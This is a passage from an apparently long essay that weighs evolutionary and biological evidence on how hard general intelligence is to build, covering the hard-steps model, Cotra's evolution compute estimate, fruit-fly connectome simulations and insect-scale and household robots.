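The date an ability appeared is a poor measure of how much trial and error came before it. Evolution can be seen as a blind search, in which animals vary at random and those that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes. This search produced general intelligence in people, which many writers on AI find encouraging. They reason that engineers, who can plan ahead and throw away bad designs, should be able to produce it with less work. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes.

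### Why our own existence is weak evidence

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success is evidence that designing intelligence is not extremely difficult by any method. In the second, engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Both assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom object that our existence can't show that it didn't.

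Suppose a trillion planets have life. If general intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there are 100 billion civilisations. If it evolves on only one in ten billion, there are 100. In both cases, every civilisation that studies its past finds that general intelligence evolved on its planet. So the fact that it evolved on ours doesn't tell us how easily it evolves.

Some philosophers would still favour the easy case because they accept the self-indication assumption, which says that your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. The easy case has a billion times as many civilisations, so our existence multiplies its odds against the hard case by a billion. Shulman and Bostrom point out an awkward consequence, which is that anyone who reasons this way and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in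 one. The main alternative is to reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and then your existence favours neither case. Shulman and Bostrom leave open which approach is right. The biology matters most to people who take the alternative, because the self-indication assumption nearly settles the matter without it.

### What other clever animals add

Any civilisation will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, but it may not find clever animals in other lineages, so the objection doesn't apply to abilities that evolved outside our ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and the two seem equally likely at first. Humans could have existed without bats, so discovering that bats echolocate makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

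The same reasoning applies to learning and tool use. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses have good memories, signal to one another visually and use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to apes. The line that led to bees separated from ours at roughly the same time as the octopus's, so the bumblebees that rolled a ball under a flower and climbed on it can't have inherited that ability from an ancestor they shared with us.

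Biologists call this convergent evolution. It is fairly good evidence that, once animals had simple nervous systems, complex learning did not take a miracle.

Comparing these animals can't show how lucky the simple nervous system was, because they all inherited one. Even eyes, which evolved many times in very different forms, all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some control genes that the common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the first neurons may have been extremely improbable and may have made every later brain possible. These animals also share the Earth's geology, so comparing them can't show how lucky that was either.

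Similar behaviour can also come from different designs, and some of those designs may not be extendable to general intelligence. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can turn it into a scientist by making it bigger. If a bee's brain is like that, we can learn little about human intelligence from the fact that bees evolved. In slides for a talk on the subject, Shulman listed three ways to interpret the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, or the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

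The fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once does not settle whether it is hard to evolve. The first species to build a technological civilisation takes over the role that a second would have filled, and people have already driven many other species to extinction. No other hominids are left. Most civilisations might therefore find no equals on their own planet even if such intelligence evolves easily.

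### The dispute over hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from timing. In 1983 he noticed that intelligent life had taken a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear. The typical time needed to evolve intelligence depends on biology and the lifetime of a star depends on physics, so he saw no reason why the two should be close. If the typical time were much shorter than a star's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. So it is probably much longer, and most planets like ours run out of time before intelligence evolves. On this account, our ancestors got through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter's later update, defines these as steps that were unlikely to happen in the time available.

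The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to explain why such steps are difficult to recognise afterwards. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, but we hear only about the successes. In those, the two easy locks take about their usual times, while each of the three hard ones takes about a quarter of an hour. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts. The time between two steps in our past therefore can't show how improbable a hard step was.

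It can limit how many there were. Life on Earth has had about four fifths of its time, if the planet stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years. On a planet where n hard steps all succeed, the chance that they are finished this early is

(4/5)^n.

This is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. Luck could have helped our ancestors past a few obstacles, but on this model it can't have sped up their evolution at every stage.

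In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They start from the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and Homo sapiens. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, which fits Carter's model reasonably well.

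Their alternative is that the early Earth was unsuitable for some of these steps. Complex cells, animals and people could each appear only after surface conditions had changed, partly through the effects of life itself. We would then have appeared late because the planet took a long time to become suitable, and luck would not be needed to explain the coincidence that impressed Carter. A step can also look unique without being improbable, since other lineages may have taken it and died out.

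Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable rival to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. That seems right, because if conditions on Earth did delay evolution, Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps no longer holds, but some steps could still have been hard.

Four of the five candidate steps were complete before insects existed. Engineers can ignore at least two of them, because a computer runs on electricity and needs neither photosynthesis nor complex cells. Only the last candidate step lies between a simple animal and a person.

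Timing also limits how many hard steps could have come late. Suppose that there were five and that the last one produced people. On Carter's model, the other four could have fallen at any time in the preceding 4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the 6 million years since our line separated from that of chimpanzees is

1 − (1 − 6/4,000)^4 ≈ 0.6%.

Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that there was at most one hard step in that period. But the same calculation gives about 45% for the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses, so judging by timing alone, another hard step between the first simple brains and apes is quite possible. Octopuses and crows are better evidence against such a step than timing is.

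### How much computation evolution used

Cotra's forecast, which relied mainly on the human brain, also included an estimate based on evolution. She asked how much computing it would take to repeat everything that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities:

- Time. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. She rounded this to 10^16.
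- Animals alive at any moment. She took 10^21, roughly the present number of nematodes, which are tiny worms.
- Computing power per animal. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode, a figure close to the 7,500 or so synapses of the best-studied species.

The product is

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

(Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 for this estimate, but Cotra's own report has 10^41.)

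Cotra used nematodes, which are not our ancestors, because small animals have always been far more numerous than large ones, so the average ancestor was probably tiny too. The length of time is the most certain input, and her rounding changes it only by a factor of two. Her estimate of the computation per worm is much less certain. The formula that Shor applied to the honeybee assigns 10^4 FLOP/s to each neuron, and a nematode of that species has 302 neurons. That gives 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s per worm and makes the total 300 times larger.

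Insects could also raise the estimate. Shulman and Bostrom put the number alive at 10^19. If each had a fruit fly's 50 million synapses, at about 1 FLOP/s per synapse, insects would perform fifty times as much computation as Cotra's nematodes. Most insects have far smaller brains than a fruit fly, so the true factor is probably much lower.

Shulman and Bostrom had made their own estimate by counting neurons. They allowed for 10^25 neurons alive at a time, over a billion years, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate that whole period in one year. Their answer was between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, but their lowest figure for simulating one neuron, about 1 FLOP/s, gives a total of 10^34 FLOP/s. A year at that speed is 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total. The most detailed simulations of neurons would take ten billion times as much computation.

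All these totals far exceed the computation used in any training run. Cotra compared hers with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 language model from xAI, is one of the largest published since, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. At her rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all animals together, 50 seconds of evolution would involve as much computation as Grok 4's training.

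According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing power available for training has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that pace, a single run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 26 years. But some of the growth comes from companies increasing their spending each year, and they can't keep doing that so fast for that long.

Cotra gave an 80% chance that a transformative model would need less computation than her evolution estimate, a 10% chance that the estimate was the relevant one, and a 10% chance that the model would need even more.

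### What the estimate leaves out

An animal's neurons respond to what it senses, so rerunning evolution also requires simulating a world for the animals to live in. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network. The forecaster Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra had left out the simulated world. Nobody knows how rich a world has to be before intelligence evolves in it. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but that simulating a realistic planet with an atmosphere might be beyond any supercomputer.

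A commenter on the forum copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* thought that very long practice at fairly simple games might be enough. If simulating neurons already takes 10^25 FLOP/s, running one world like Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total. But a single game could hardly hold 10^21 animals. If each worm had its own copy, the worlds would take 50 million times as much compute as the worms' neurons. One simulated Earth shared by all the worms might take less compute than that or far more. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists one estimate of 10^45 FLOP, based on thermodynamics, and another of 10^60 FLOP for a simulation down to molecules.

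Such figures probably exaggerate the problem. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. Engineers could build one that rewards reasoning directly, with tests that get gradually harder. In nature, much of selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and large brains often did an animal more harm than good.

The selection effect can also increase the computation required, because the 10^41 FLOP estimate is for a search that succeeded. If only one planet in a thousand succeeds with that much computation, someone repeating the search should expect to need about a thousand attempts. The same list includes an estimate, attributed to Ege Erdil, that effects of this kind could multiply the requirement by up to a million.

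Training by gradients is a strong argument on the other side. Suppose a network has a million connections and an engineer wants to know how a small change to each would affect its errors. Finding out by trial and error takes a million separate tests. The usual training method works backwards from the error and calculates all million answers with about as much computation as three tests. Natural selection has no equivalent. An animal may make millions of mistakes in its life, but selection depends only on how many descendants it leaves.

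Pope (2023) adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The next generation starts again with slightly different genes. A network in training keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so Pope considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training.

Results so far support this. Cotra noted that networks had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than those abilities took to evolve. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, a model trained with as much computation as evolution performed in 50 seconds would be no cleverer than the first animals with neurons. Language models are much more capable than that, though they benefit from learning from text that people wrote.

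Gradient descent only adjusts the connections of a network that somebody has already designed, towards a goal that somebody has already chosen, whereas evolution also altered the design of the learner.

### Has anyone repeated evolution's design work?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks this design work is most of the job and that people have done little of it. He argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that general intelligence depends on a number of significant ideas about how minds work, and that researchers probably don't have enough of them yet. More computing doesn't supply these ideas, and he thinks adding researchers helps only a little, because many ideas depend on earlier ones and so come slowly.

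Shulman and Cotra both suggested that with enough computing power, people could eventually find general intelligence by running a very large artificial evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but he expects a first attempt to produce little or nothing beyond what the programmers had built in. Engineers could save computation with shortcuts, such as a simpler world or a narrower test of fitness, but these may remove the kind of variation that the search needs. Simulating everything in more detail would avoid this problem but take more computation. Evolution also took a very long series of generations, and extra computers can't run them all at once because each generation depends on the one before.

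He is equally doubtful of claims that AI already has one of evolution's ingredients. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which resembles competition between animals. But animals compete in many ways at once, in a world that changes as they do, and self-play at Go captures only a little of this.

Benson-Tilsen argues that breeders can produce faster horses without understanding genetics because evolution had already filled the horses' genomes with good designs. AI researchers have no such designs to select from, so the success of breeding doesn't show that selection would work for them without ideas.

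The best reply is that text gives language models a rough substitute for evolution, which is close to Karpathy's view of pretraining. How much this helps depends on whether people's writing shows how they think or only what they concluded. Evolution had no ideas in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but it produced good designs without anyone understanding them. Training has done some of the same on a smaller scale, since nobody wrote the rules by which a language model forms a sentence.

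In a later debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen's opponent argued that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop producing gains. They first trained models only to predict text, then added training on people's ratings of answers, and later on problems whose answers a program can check. Each change raised the limit on what the models could learn. The opponent added that researchers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that they don't have to find every missing idea themselves if they can build systems good enough at AI research to find the rest. This last point supports the claim that current systems will speed up research, which could be true even if Benson-Tilsen is right about scaling.

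They also disagreed about data. Benson-Tilsen cited the huge number of examples that language models need as a sign that their design lacks something. His opponent cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, such models have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That suggests the amount of data a model needs depends partly on engineering, but GPT-2 used language far less well than an adult does.

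Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument about rerunning evolution, since nobody has come close to doing it, but it is less clear that anyone needs to. He admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding is necessary, and the success of fairly simple training methods since 2020 is some evidence that less is needed than he thinks.

### From the insect to the human

The step from other apes to people was small in several respects. It took about 6 million years, or 1% of the time since the first neurons, and probably a short addition to the genome. It also took little computation by evolution's standards. There were fewer than 10 million people before farming, and Cotra allows each brain 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 6 million years, which is 2 × 10^14 seconds, the brains in our line performed at most

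10^7 × 10^15 × 2 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

That is one fifty-thousandth of Cotra's total for all animals, though still 4 billion times the estimate for Grok 4.

The step from ape to human intelligence may have been small but still unlikely. Even if only one line of apes in a thousand would have taken it in the time available, we would see the same short interval and the same modest amount of computation, because only a line that took it would have descendants able to ask how it happened. The evidence from convergent evolution doesn't show how likely this step was, because it only covers intelligence up to the level of crows, elephants and octopuses.

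Animals with simple nervous systems evolved into capable learners several times, so a machine that truly matched a bee probably wouldn't need an astronomically lucky step to reach the level of a crow. The evolutionary record contains only one case of human intelligence, which is about as consistent with an easy step from crow to human as with a very hard one. The compute-matching argument depends on that step being easy, because its defenders expect hardware to be the main difference between an insect-level machine and a human-level one.

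## How machines with bodies compare

The missing-insect objection starts from the factual claim that no machine matches a whole insect in the insect's own world. That is still true in 2026, but machines fall much further short in some parts of an insect's life than in others. The fruit fly is the best place to start because researchers have mapped its nervous system and built detailed simulations of its body.

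### From a wiring diagram to a running model

The fly's connectome includes the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but researchers must also decide what each neuron does with the signals it receives to turn the connectome into a working model. Most models of the whole fly use a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, which also leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

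Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of this kind for the fly's brain in 2024, and later models mostly reuse its numbers. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give its equations as

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and τₛ dg/dt = −g.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is input that is still taking effect. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) set how fast the voltage and the input fade. A neuron fires at −45 mV, and each neuron it connects to then has its g changed by

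± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV.

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them, which researchers infer from microscope images.

A single connection has little effect under this rule. The equations imply that a signal raises the voltage by at most 16% of the jump in g. A resting neuron's voltage must rise by 7 mV for it to fire, so g has to jump by about 44 mV, which takes about 160 synapses at once. The average connection in the map that Minnick and colleagues used has three synapses. A neuron therefore fires only when many others signal to it within a few milliseconds, or when a few signal repeatedly.

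Such a model is cheap to run. Minnick and colleagues simulate 172,433 neurons. If a program updates each one 10,000 times a second, with about ten operations per update, it needs

172,433 × 10,000 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s,

which a laptop can manage. Anyone who thinks that neurons this simple are good enough must conclude that a fly's worth of computing has been on sale for years. Nobody has built a fly with it, so computing power can't be the only thing missing, as the compute-matching argument would suggest.

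The map doesn't record the strength of each synapse, the electrical junctions between neurons, or the chemicals that make a hungry fly respond differently from a full one. Its synapse counts are also rough. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, used maps of two flies. The female's map has 41.8 million synapses and the male's has 124 million, although the two have nearly the same number of neurons. The true counts are unlikely to differ threefold, so most of the difference probably comes from the software that finds synapses in the images.

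### Training a body to walk and fly

Other researchers have asked whether a trained network can move a fly's body without using the fly's wiring. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a simulated body from microscope images of a female fly. It has 67 rigid parts, joints that allow 102 separate movements, and sticky feet. The physics program MuJoCo calculates the forces on it.

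Ordinary neural networks learned to control this body by reinforcement learning. At each step, the physics program calculated what the fly's senses would register, the network sent commands to the joints, and the program moved the body. The network received more reward the more closely the simulated fly followed the filmed path of a real fly. The walking network also had to copy the real fly's leg movements.

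The walking network trained on about 13,000 clips, totalling 64 minutes of walking, over roughly a billion simulation steps. On 3,200 new paths, its median error in orientation was 4 degrees, and the simulated fly kept about as many feet on the ground at each speed as real flies do. The flying network trained on only 43 seconds of film, but it started with a built-in wingbeat and needed only to adjust it. On 56 new flights, its median error in position was a quarter of a millimetre, about a twelfth of the fly's length. The fly also learned to follow a winding trench without touching the walls, using two simulated eyes of 32 by 32 pixels and a second network to steer.

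This is close to insect-level movement, at least in a simulation. But one network controls walking with the wings folded and another controls flight with the legs locked, so the simulated fly can't take off or land. The researchers also adjusted the simulated air forces until the fly could hover. In the walking and flying tests, the networks received outside instructions at every moment about where the body should go next. A real fly has to decide that for itself and find food on the way.

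### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

The obvious next step is to put the mapped brain into the simulated body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and produced several behaviours. In the company's video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

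The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Food activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
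4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used a handful of them and left out the nerve cord. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a car also needs an engine, and here trained controllers filled that role by turning the commands into movement. Eon also simulated the fly's visual system, but calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

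The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body that can already walk and groom will make almost any signal, even a random one, look like behaviour. The foundation itself promotes research on brain emulation.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, similarly showed that a simulated fly can walk with the wrong brain, so its walking is not evidence that the brain model is correct. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected the simulated nervous system of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to the simulated body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked.

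Eon says that it chose the links between brain and body by hand, so Brunton's team did not quite reproduce Eon's method. But in both cases trained software controlled the walking. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the simulated body with Vaxenburg, told The Transmitter that a random network might have done as well as Eon's. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

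### What the wiring does without training

A better test would use no trained parts and compare the real wiring with a shuffled version. Minnick and colleagues did this in an October 2026 preprint, using a map that includes the nerve cord. Before they gave the network a body, they stimulated 15 groups of neurons whose effects in real flies are known and checked whether the right neurons responded. Seven of the 15 passed, including the paths from sugar on the mouthparts to the feeding muscle and from an approaching object to the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an escape jump.

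The giant fibre itself could not make the simulated fly jump. It has only 13 chemical synapses, counting both sides, onto the neurons that drive the jumping muscles, and the model needs about 160 for one signal to make a neuron fire. In a real fly, an electrical junction helps carry the signal, but the map doesn't include it. When the researchers added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the muscle neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

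Minnick and colleagues then put the network into a simulated body and let it look for 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas. Over 20 runs through all nine arenas, the simulated fly reached an average of 30.25 sources per run. With its wiring shuffled, it averaged 5.80, and a random walk at the same speed averaged 2.20. When the researchers turned off the fly's senses and replayed its leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, it reached about 2% of an arena's sources. They concluded that navigation needs both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

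The wiring did less of the navigating than this suggests. The researchers had written a rule that turns the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied one number to this rule, a measure of how attractive the odour was. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffling experiment tests only that number. In a preprint the next month, Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt their system and found out how much depends on the number.

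| Version of the rebuilt fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, number fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, number fixed at 1 | 22.9 |
| Memory centre disabled, number fixed at 1 | 24.8 |

When the number was the same for both, a fly with scrambled wiring found as much food as one with a real fly's wiring. With the male's map, the scrambled version found more than the real one even when the number differed, 23.6 sources to 19.7. The rebuild never reached the original score, and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description with his own choices, but it is hard to see how either problem would account for the main result. His own version, which has no odour rule, reached only 5.0 sources with the female's map and 3.9 with the male's. It did about as well when he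 replayed its movements without its senses.

He also looked for behaviour that needs no such rule, and found some. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis in every run. When he pushed on a leg joint, the fly's leg muscles resisted, as a real fly's do. A growing dark disc produced a take-off signal in the male in all 16 runs of each of 12 conditions, but never in the female. The resistance reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he changed the properties of the simulated muscles or replaced them with motors, so it seems to come from the wiring.

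Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay level in the air. In free flight they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. When Muñoz Arias let a controller trained by reinforcement learning move the wings, the flies flew, and a neuron in the connectome could turn them. He suggests that coordination may depend on synapse strengths, electrical junctions and chemicals that the connectome doesn't include, or that the simulated body is wrong. Some of his comparisons use only five shuffled networks, so the real network would fall outside their range by chance a third of the time. The results that hold for both animals are more reliable.

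The network can also learn, though it first needed a repair. Minnick and colleagues paired an odour with a signal that stands for dopamine and weakens synapses in the memory centre. The simulated fly came to avoid the odour, but it did so just as well after receiving the signal alone, because about two thirds of the relevant neurons fired all the time. In a real fly, 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. The researchers then cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%. After six training episodes, none of the 20 flies trained with the odour and signal together went to the odour, while all 20 that had received the signal alone still did. This is real associative learning, but the researchers imposed the reward signal from outside and chose which synapses could change.

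### Wiring as a head start

A connectome can also be a starting point for training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the map of a fly's brain as the layout of a network and trained it to control the simulated body. The network first imitated an ordinary network that could already walk and fly, then improved by reinforcement learning. In the sharpest turns, its heading was off by 8.3 degrees. A network with the same number of connections at each neuron but shuffled partners was off by 13.6 degrees, an ordinary network with more adjustable values by 13.9, and a completely random layout by 125. The fly's layout also did best on an easier straight walk, though the order of the others was slightly different.

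Glutamate mostly inhibits neurons in a fly's brain. Minnick and Muñoz Arias treated it that way, but Jin and colleagues treated it as exciting neurons, so many connections in their trained network probably had the wrong sign. The layout helped anyway, even when the researchers ignored how many synapses each connection had. The advantage therefore seems to come from which neurons connect rather than from finer details. This fits Zador's view that inherited wiring makes learning easier. It is also an example of current methods plus an addition, although here the addition improved a skill that an ordinary network already had.

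### Small flying robots

Unlike a simulated fly, a real robot of that size needs a power supply, and engineers have usually left that and the computer on the ground to make the robot light enough to fly. Harvard's RoboBee, which flew in 2013, weighed 80 milligrams, slightly less than a honeybee, and used about 19 milliwatts, about as much as an insect of its size. But it got its power through a wire, and a computer in the room controlled it, using cameras to track its position. In 2019 the same laboratory flew a 259-milligram version that carried solar cells and its own power electronics, but it stayed up only briefly, under lamps about three times as bright as the sun.

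In 2025 Kevin Chen's group at MIT reported a 750-milligram robot that could turn somersaults and hover for 1,000 seconds. Earlier robots of this size usually wore out much sooner. The MIT robot too had a wire and depended on external cameras, so it matches an insect in some of its movement but not in navigation.

Larger robots can carry what they need to navigate. Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology showed this in 2024 with a 56-gram drone, which weighs as much as about 500 honeybees. On the way out, the drone stores a few heavily compressed views of its surroundings, along with the distance and direction from each to the next. On the way back, it flies the recorded distance and then moves until its current view matches the stored one. This corrects the small errors that build up in path integration, much as landmarks do for an ant.

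The drone followed routes of up to 100 metres and needed less than 20 bytes of memory per metre, or 2 kilobytes for the longest route. This is good evidence that navigation doesn't have to require a large computer. But the drone goes home the way it came, while a desert ant runs straight back over ground it has never crossed, and a honeybee may forage several kilometres from its hive. Opteran, a company that grew out of research at the University of Sheffield, says that its navigation software for robots copies parts of the honeybee's brain. It would take independent tests in unfamiliar places to show how much of a bee's ability the software has.

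Machines do better on the ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich sent a four-legged robot on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for people. They had trained its controller in simulation to combine camera data with readings from sensors in its legs, so that it could rely on the leg sensors when snow or tall grass made the camera data misleading. The robot weighs as much as a large dog and doesn't face an insect's problems, but it walked on real ground, and Moravec and Brooks had nothing like it in the 1990s.

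### Robots for homes and workplaces

Most of the money in robotics goes to robots built to do human jobs, and many of these now use a vision-language-action model. Such a model usually begins as a neural network trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots, often steered by a person using remote control. Each recording pairs an instruction and camera images with the movement that followed.

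RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, represents each movement as a short list of numbers for how far to move and turn the hand and how wide to open the gripper. The model divides the range of each number into 256 levels, so it can produce movements the same way it produces words. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model produces the next movement. The largest version of RT-2 ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second, whereas a fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second. Because producing one step at a time is slow, many later models produce a short, smooth sequence of movements at once.

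DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials. In situations missing from the robot's training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous model, which had learned less from the internet. The improvement was mostly in choosing what to do. The robot could pick out an object it had never handled because it had learned about such objects from pictures, but it didn't learn any new movements from them.

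In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. An unfamiliar home is much closer to an open-ended environment than a laboratory table is. However, the company ran these tests itself, and the robot did not succeed reliably. A household robot that failed at even one chore in ten would still need supervision.

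### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who built Genghis and later co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has called the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Fortune, 2025). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that humanoids will not learn to use their hands well despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, that investors are spending on their training.

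His argument is about data. Some companies hope that humanoids will learn to handle objects by watching videos of people. But people rely heavily on touch. The palm and fingers of one hand have about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numb fingertips will fumble with a match even while looking at it. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether the match is starting to slip. If that information is essential, more video will not be enough. Language and image models could learn from the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of touch recordings.

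The simulated fly offers a little support for the idea that movement depends on this kind of sensing. When Muñoz Arias swapped the settings of the sensors in its legs, the reflex that normally resists a push worked in reverse.

People who build robots can answer that a machine need not do a job the way a person does. An operator who steers a robot through cameras often feels nothing of what it touches, yet can make it fold a shirt, so the images must contain enough information for that task. This argument works well for folding shirts but is less convincing for tasks such as threading a needle or finding a key in a pocket, where remote operators are slow or can't see what they are doing. Robot builders can also add the missing sense. Figure AI, which makes humanoids, announced a robot in October 2025 whose fingertips, it says, can detect a force of three grams. If such sensors work, Brooks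 may be right about video and still wrong about humanoids, but the companies will have to collect the touch data themselves.

The two sides also disagree about dates. Scientific American reports that Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Neither is neutral, since Huang sells chips used to train robots and Brooks has his own robots to sell.

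Brooks's argument counts against scaling by training on more video, but not against adding touch to current methods. Insects don't strengthen the argument, because an ant's jaws are too different from a human hand.

### The checklist

Each of the six abilities on the checklist for a whole insect is now at least partly present in some machine. The legged robot covers the most. It controls its body on rough ground, recovers when it slips and carries its own battery, but its controller doesn't learn as it walks, and a person has to recharge the battery. Several of the other machines are good at one thing because their builders left out the rest. RoboBee could be as light as a bee because its battery and computer were kept off the robot, and the trained fly could specialize in flying because it didn't need to eat.

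The table lists a strong candidate for each ability. Nobody has tested these machines against one another or against an insect on all six abilities, so the machine listed may not be the best.

| Ability | Machine | What it does | What it lacks | Other abilities it partly covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of repertoire | Household robot with π0.5 | Does several chores in unfamiliar homes with one model | Does only chores, and people maintain and charge it | Recovery from surprises |
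| Control of the body | Simulated fly of Vaxenburg and colleagues | Walks and flies along new paths much as real flies do | A real body, and any way to take off or land | None |
| Learning speed | Simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues | Learns to avoid an odour in six training episodes | Learns only this kind of lesson, after researchers adjusted its synapses | None without a hand-written steering rule |
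| Recovery from surprises | Four-legged robot from ETH Zurich | Keeps its footing when its cameras are misled | Can't learn a new task on the way | Control of the body |
| Survival without help | Robot vacuum cleaner | Returns to its charger when its battery runs low | Depends on people for electricity, repairs and rescue | Recovery from surprises, in a tidy room |
| Energy use | RoboBee | Flies on about 19 milliwatts | Its power supply and control computer are not on board | Control of the body |

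## How machines fare in open-ended worlds

A bee's meadow changes from week to week as flowers open and wither and spiders move in, and the bee has to cope with whatever turns up. According to the missing-insect objection, machines can't do this, whether or not they have bodies. Researchers can test programs by putting them into an unfamiliar simulated world or game and seeing how quickly they adapt.

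Most of these worlds are new to the program but not open-ended, because a designer has fixed the rules and decided what counts as winning.

### An arena for animal tests

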